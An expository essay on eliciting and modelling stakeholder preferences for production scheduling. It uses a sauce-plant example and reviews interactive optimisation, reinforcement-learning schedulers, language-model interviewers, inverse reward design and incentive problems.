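Corrections are more useful if the planner says which goals they serve. In NIMBUS, a method Ceyhan describes, the user looks at a plan and sorts the goals into those that should improve, improve up to a stated level, stay the same, get worse if necessary, or change freely. The sauce planner might ask for lateness of at most 10 pallet-days, keep overtime the same, and allow more stock. The software then looks for a plan that fits. If the first plan was Pareto-efficient, she has to let at least one goal get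 worse to improve another, so she has to consider the trade-off but doesn't have to put a number on it.

### What one comparison reveals

Suppose the planner thinks the backlog weight $w_2$ should lie between 0.5 and 3, with the other weights at 1. An analyst shows her the two weekly plans compared at the start. The three long runs score $1500+400w_2$ and the split tomato run scores 1,940, where lower is better. She prefers the split run, so

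$$1500+400w_2>1940,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad w_2>1.1$$

That answer removes about a quarter of the range. The next question should compare two plans that tie near the middle of what remains. If one plan costs €410 more in setups and overtime but prevents 10 pallet-days of lateness, the two tie at a weight of 2.05, and either answer halves the remaining range.

Comparisons reveal less when several weights are unknown. If the overtime weight $w_4$ is also open, her preference for the split run means only that

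$$w_2>0.5+0.6\,w_4$$

If both weights could be anywhere from 0 to 3, this rules out 47% of the combinations but doesn't determine either weight. The calculation also assumes that the formula accounts for her reasons. If she chose the split run because a break between runs lets the maintenance team look at the machine, the software will wrongly give lateness more weight.

### A scheduler with adjustable priorities

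Reinforcement learning usually builds the weights for each goal into the reward function, so a manager who changes priorities has to wait for the software to retrain. *A Dynamic Multi-objective Scheduling Approach for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Hengel, Wagner and Ruskowski, describes a scheduler built at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) that avoids this retraining. Machines bid for each task, and the highest bid wins. The software learns a separate way of bidding for each goal, then combines the bids using the manager's weights.

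Suppose the sauce company has two lines, one fast and one that uses less energy. For a mustard order, the fast line bids 0.9 on punctuality and 0.2 on energy, and the economical line bids 0.5 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.9 on punctuality and 0.1 on energy, the combined bids are 0.83 and 0.53, so the fast line gets the order. If the manager lowers the punctuality weight below 0.6 and raises the energy weight so that the two still sum to 1, the economical line gets the order without any retraining.

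Hengel and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial problems with four machines and ten jobs of five tasks each, in which faster processing used more energy. They tested the combined-bid scheduler on 100 problems with weights of 0.9 for lateness and 0.1 for energy. A conventional version with the same weights in its reward had a mean lateness of 8.0, compared with 10.5 for the combined-bid scheduler, but used about 1% more energy. In the text, they rank the combined-bid scheduler first on overall reward, but the figures they report are 0.917 for that scheduler and 0.925 for the conventional version.

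The researchers then moved the weights in steps of 0.2 from lateness alone to energy alone. Energy use fell from 2,350 to 1,919, and mean lateness rose from 5.8 to 66.4. Adjusting the weights therefore works, but it doesn't always produce an efficient plan. A simple rule that always chose the lowest energy use did better on both goals than the energy-only setting, with energy use of 1,818 and lateness of 61.1.

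Hengel and colleagues set the weights themselves and no manager took part in these tests, so the results don't show whether a manager could find a suitable setting. The manager still has to state weights, but being able to change them and see a new schedule immediately should make that easier, since the manager can judge a weight by its effect on the schedule.

### Questionnaires for workers and ratings from experts

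*Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* involved people from the car industry. Its system assigns workers to production lines using their experience, a strain score from wearable sensors, and questionnaires about how much they like particular combinations of line and product. It treats medical restrictions as constraints.

A fairness score rewards the system for spreading popular and unpopular tasks evenly:

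$$S=1-4\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance between workers' average preference scores, each of which lies between 0 and 1. If one worker averages 0.9 and another 0.3, the score is 0.64. If both average 0.3, the score rises to 1, the maximum, even though neither worker is better off. A separate term for preference can prevent this, but that term had zero weight in the settings that focused on experience or strain.

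With the simplest of three assignment methods, focusing on preference gave workers tasks they rated at 0.60 on average, with average experience at 0.42. Focusing on experience raised average experience to 0.60 but lowered the average preference rating to 0.43, so someone still has to decide which schedule the plant should use.

Ten experts tried the system on realistic planning weeks, changed its settings and rated the results. On average, they rated the assignment of orders 8.03 out of 10 and the assignment of workers 8.47. The paper gives the number of test sessions as 10 in one place and 16 in another. The scores show that the experts were satisfied, but the paper reports no ratings of schedules that planners had made by hand, so we can't tell whether the system improved on current practice.

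The experts' comments may be more useful than their scores. Besides objecting to early completion, they said that workers should stay on one line for a whole shift, because moving takes time that the model left out. They also noticed that the system assigned machine operators to setups, which specialised staff carry out. The formula included none of these points, and the experts raised them once they could look at completed schedules.

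The workers had a narrower say. Their questionnaires covered which tasks they liked, and the paper doesn't report that they were asked to judge the schedules. Because the system fixes the production times before it assigns workers, their answers can affect who works a night shift on a line but not whether the line runs at night.

### Targets and firm limits

In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) let people set two levels for each goal. The soft bound is the level they would like to reach, and the hard bound is the level they will not go beyond.

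Using both a soft and a hard bound could resolve the conflict over Friday's stock at the sauce plant, where finance wanted at most 100 pallets and the sales staff's minimums added up to 120. If finance sets a soft bound of 100 and a hard bound of 140, the software can return a plan with 120 pallets and show finance that the plan exceeds the soft bound by 20.

The method works in rounds. The user sets initial bounds, and the software shows a few efficient options that suit them. The user then moves one bound. The software treats the new value as an imprecise sign of what the user wants and assumes the user is most interested in the options closest to the moved bound. It updates its estimates of the bounds and weights, then chooses new options. The software also checks separately for options just outside the hard bounds. For instance, a planner who set a four-hour limit on overtime would probably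 want to know if a fifth hour would prevent 30 late pallet-days.

Chen and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users, and it often found better options than methods based on comparing pairs or ranking. They then asked 21 online participants to choose magazine cover images that balanced realism against vivid colour. After two rounds, participants had better options when they set bounds than when they compared pairs or ranked all the images, though the differences were only just statistically significant. Participants found setting bounds more expressive but also more tiring than the other methods.

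These participants were real people, but the researchers told them what balance to aim for. The study can therefore show how well people convey a goal they were given, but it shows less about how they work out what they want.

In the third test, which was closer to professional work, one expert planned radiation treatment for three past cervical cancer cases, with six competing goals and 30 minutes per case. A score of 1 meant that the plans were as good on average as those clinicians had approved. Setting bounds scored 1.11, and the other methods scored 0.80 to 0.82. Production planners also combine targets with firm limits, so the method may well suit them, but one expert and three cases are weak evidence even for radiotherapy.

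### Language models as interviewers

Grumbach and Görlitz cite a 2011 study by Kjellsdotter Ivert and Jonsson of three manufacturers whose planning systems left them dependent on consultants. Several 2026 studies test whether a language model could instead help turn people's answers into a formula.

*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes a system that interviews the user before writing an optimisation model. It looks for gaps in the user's description, asks at most one question per turn, and stops once the goal, choices, constraints and required data are clear. The user can correct a summary before the system writes the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system solved 75% of the problems in IndustryOR, a set of industrial optimisation exercises. These exercises come with a written problem statement, so the score mainly reflects modelling skill and is weak evidence of how well the interview works.

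Language models can make errors even when the problem is clear. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) reports that in one workflow, three language models all scored 100% on a problem where each job has fixed machines. When jobs could use alternative machines, each scored 66.7% on the stricter of two accuracy measures.

To test whole conversations, *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) had language models play the stakeholders too. The task was to give each of ten San Francisco schools one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. Each simulated parent, principal or transport coordinator had a hidden table of weights for how much different results mattered to it, but had to talk like a person. For example, a parent would say that dropping a child off before eight was hard, without mentioning a weight.

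The researchers compared several versions of the software across nearly 3,500 conversations. Conversations led to the stakeholder's best schedule 65% of the time. A single exchange did so only 17% of the time, even when the stakeholder tried to explain everything at the start. Software with instructions and tools designed for the task did better in fewer turns than a general chatbot, partly because the chatbot could make modelling errors that nobody noticed.

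The gap between 65% and 17% is good evidence for asking, proposing and asking again. But each simulated stakeholder had complete preferences from the start and could check a schedule against them, so the study tests how well software uncovers existing preferences. A real parent may not yet have preferences about some of the trade-offs.

Ceyhan, who works for the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, also used a simulated decision-maker. His system translates requests such as "a little cheaper than the second plan" into settings for an optimiser. It needed fewer trial solutions than established methods, but the quality of its results varied more. When he applied it to past assignments of couriers to orders, it sometimes mistranslated a preference. He recommends showing users the settings so that they can correct them. This might not help a sauce planner who can't interpret them, so the system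 should probably also describe what changed in the plan.

Another risk is that software asks too few questions. Ceyhan describes OR-Clarify, a 2026 test by Ge and colleagues that checks which questions software asks, when it stops asking, and whether it makes up missing business rules without saying so. At the sauce plant, software that assumed any sauce could run last would produce a plan that looked plausible but put customers with allergies at risk.

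Experiments with human participants have also used assigned goals. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) recruited 131 people online to improve plans and paid them a bonus based on their plans' scores. One group received explanations from a language model and the other from fixed templates. Paying for scores gives the researchers a clear measure of success, but it gives participants no reason to care about anything the score leaves out, and a plant needs to learn about those other concerns from its staff.

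### The written objective as evidence

Asking stakeholders good questions will still leave a plant with an incomplete formula. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, has software treat that formula as evidence of what its author wanted under the conditions the author had in mind.

The idea uses a standard model of imperfect choice, in which people usually pick better options but sometimes don't. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list written reward functions among the things to which researchers have extended this model. Roughly, the probability that an author writes a particular formula, given a particular true goal, is

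$$P(\text{formula}\mid\text{true goal})\;\propto\;e^{\beta V}$$

where $V$ is how well the formula's plans serve the true goal under the expected conditions and $\beta$ is how reliably the author chooses. The software can then work backwards from the formula to the goals that might lie behind it.

Suppose the sauce plant's software considers two possible goals, one that includes machine reliability and one that doesn't. When finance wrote the formula, the planner was trimming every plan to make time for servicing, so the formula worked about equally well for both goals. Its omission of servicing is therefore no evidence that servicing doesn't matter, and each goal is as likely as it was before.

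This matters when the company releases plans without her. Suppose two hours of servicing cost €100 in lost output, while skipping them costs €1,000 if reliability matters and nothing if it doesn't. If both cases are equally likely, skipping has an expected cost of €500, so the software should keep the service slot or ask about it. A conventional optimiser would drop the slot. Inverse reward design helps only if reliability is among the software's candidate goals and someone has recorded the conditions for which finance wrote the formula.

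Assistance games go further by including the conversation in the model. A game here is a situation whose result depends on the choices of several parties. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's goals, but only the person has direct information about them. The machine therefore has a reason to ask questions and accept corrections. For example, if the planner overrides a plan, software built this way would treat the change as information about her goals rather than a disturbance to work around.

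Neither idea seems to have been tested in production yet. The basic assistance game also has only one person, with one set of goals, so it doesn't settle whose answer counts when finance and the evening shift disagree.

### What an answer is worth

Questions take people's time, so software should ask only when an answer could improve the decision. Suppose a shop's mustard order is about to be late. A day's delay is equally likely to cost €200 or €1,000, and rushing the order costs €500.

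| | If delay costs 2 | If delay costs 10 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay without asking | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Rush without asking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask, then choose | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Without an answer from the shop, the plant should rush the order, at a cost of 5. With an answer, it delays the order if delay is cheap and rushes it otherwise, which lowers the expected cost to 3.5. The answer is therefore worth 1.5, or €150, and the plant should call the shop if the call costs less than that. If rushing cost only 1, the plant would rush the order whatever the shop said, so it would have no reason to ask.

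An unreliable answer is worth less. If the shop's answer is right with probability $q$, its value is

$$\frac{8q-5}{2}$$

as long as this is positive. At 80% reliability the answer is worth 0.7, less than half as much as a certain one. At 62.5% or below it is worth nothing, because the plant should rush the order even if the shop says that it can wait.

### Inconsistent answers and preferences formed on the spot

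People sometimes contradict themselves, so a method that rules out weights after every answer can end up ruling out all of them. The model of imperfect choice avoids this by adjusting the probability of each weight instead. Suppose the planner's backlog weight is equally likely to be 1 or 1.5. At 1 the three long runs are €40 better, and at 1.5 the split run is €160 better. If she chooses the split run and $\beta$ is 0.01 per euro, the probability of 1.5 rises from 50% to 67%. The same answer to a similar question later raises it to 81%, provided that any mistakes in the two answers are independent. A contradictory answer would lower the probability without ruling out either weight.

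This assumes that she has a fixed preference and makes random errors in expressing it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) reject that assumption in *Constructive Alignment*, drawing on decades of psychology to argue that people often form a preference while answering, so asking helps to shape it. In a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment described by its survival rate over one described by its death rate, although the odds were the same. Answers can also change with the order of the questions, and with whether people choose between options, rate them or price them.

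At the sauce plant, the same worker might answer "Would you accept one late evening a week?" and "Is it enough to have four evenings free?" differently. The analyst could ask both versions and treat a weight as uncertain if the answers differ. Asking more workers with the same wording would not fix this problem.

Showing stakeholders the consequences before asking what they want should also help. A worker can judge next week's shifts more easily than the importance of "predictability". Drossman and colleagues note that stakeholders often discover which trade-offs they will accept only after seeing a concrete proposal, and the car industry experts' comments fit this. But whoever chooses the proposals influences the answers. If every draft schedule includes late evenings, the workers can't show that they would prefer a slower week with none. Chen and colleagues' search outside the stated limits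 reduces this problem, and the workers could also ask for drafts of their own.

Repeated review can catch answers that people regret. The evening shift might accept a new rota in March and object in May, after the buses switch to their summer timetable. Continued acceptance would be weaker evidence that the rota suits the workers, because Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak. If practical, the plant could run two rotas for a month each before asking the workers which they prefer, so that they compare two experiences instead of defending an earlier choice.

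Even a stable preference may not identify the most useful plan. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) collected 5,584 preferences between step-by-step plans for mathematics and trivia questions, and recorded how 126 users fared when carrying out plans. According to its subtitle, aligning models with preferences is "misaligned with what helps users". A production planner might similarly prefer a tidy schedule that proves hard to run, so the plant should compare the schedules people chose with how well production ran under them.

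Tan and colleagues argue more broadly that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other, and that AI systems should otherwise follow standards the stakeholders have agreed on. Much of a bottling schedule is a task of this narrow kind, since most people will trade off stock against lateness. A worker who refuses to trade away collecting a child from nursery isn't being inconsistent, and the plant can respect that refusal by adding a constraint to the schedule.

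### Answers that people give for advantage

The mustard calculation assumed that the shop answers honestly. If shops learn that a high figure gets their order rushed, they will all say 10. The plant then learns nothing from the answer, and the answer's value falls from 1.5 to zero. Tan and colleagues list this problem, which economists call incentive incompatibility, among their objections to optimising people's combined preferences.

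Charging customers for rush orders can stop them from exaggerating how urgent their orders are. If rushing an order costs the plant 5 and the plant charges the shop that amount, a shop that would lose 2 from a delay will wait, and a shop that would lose 10 will pay. However, a small shop may need the mustard badly and still be unable to afford the fee. The plant can also ask for facts it can check, such as how many jars the shop has left, instead of asking how urgent the order is.

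Charging workers for a free evening would be perverse, but the plant could let each worker refuse evening work the same number of times per quarter, so that nobody gains by calling every evening important. The plant would then learn which evenings matter most to each worker, but not whether one worker's third refusal matters more than another's first. It would have to settle that comparison some other way, as with the rules for combining several parties' goals.

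### People nobody asks

Some studies choose software's goals on workers' behalf. In *Knowledge-aware and Learning-focused Multi-Objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Maintenance Technician Assignment*, Bolling and Kubler (2024) wanted to keep assignment software from sending every repair to the most skilled technician. They gave it the goals of raising the technicians' total knowledge, sharing repairs evenly, and letting each technician specialise to some degree. They consulted maintenance experts about how knowledge spreads, but don't report asking any technicians what they wanted.

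In the simulation, the trained software still tended to favour one of the three technicians. Bolling and Kubler think this is most likely because the knowledge reward was usually in the thousands, while another reward lay between 0 and 1. Asking the technicians might have revealed whether they wanted more variety or whether some would rather keep to the repairs they already do well, though it would not have fixed the difference in scale.

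Drossman and colleagues report that Boston's attempt to set school start times by optimisation failed because stakeholders felt excluded. In San Francisco, researchers gave principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators interactive tools to explore possible schedules and see the trade-offs, and the participants converged on a schedule that addressed their concerns. The two cities differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much the tools contributed. But the comparison suggests that a plant should involve people while the schedule can still change, not just survey them about a finished one.

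A plant can find some of the people it has missed by asking who will have to do something differently if the plan changes. At the sauce plant, these include the maintenance team and the cleaners who come in after the last run. The plant can't ask the agency workers who will join in June what they want, because nobody knows yet who they are. A rule that applies to whoever is on the shift, such as a week's notice of overtime, would still protect them.
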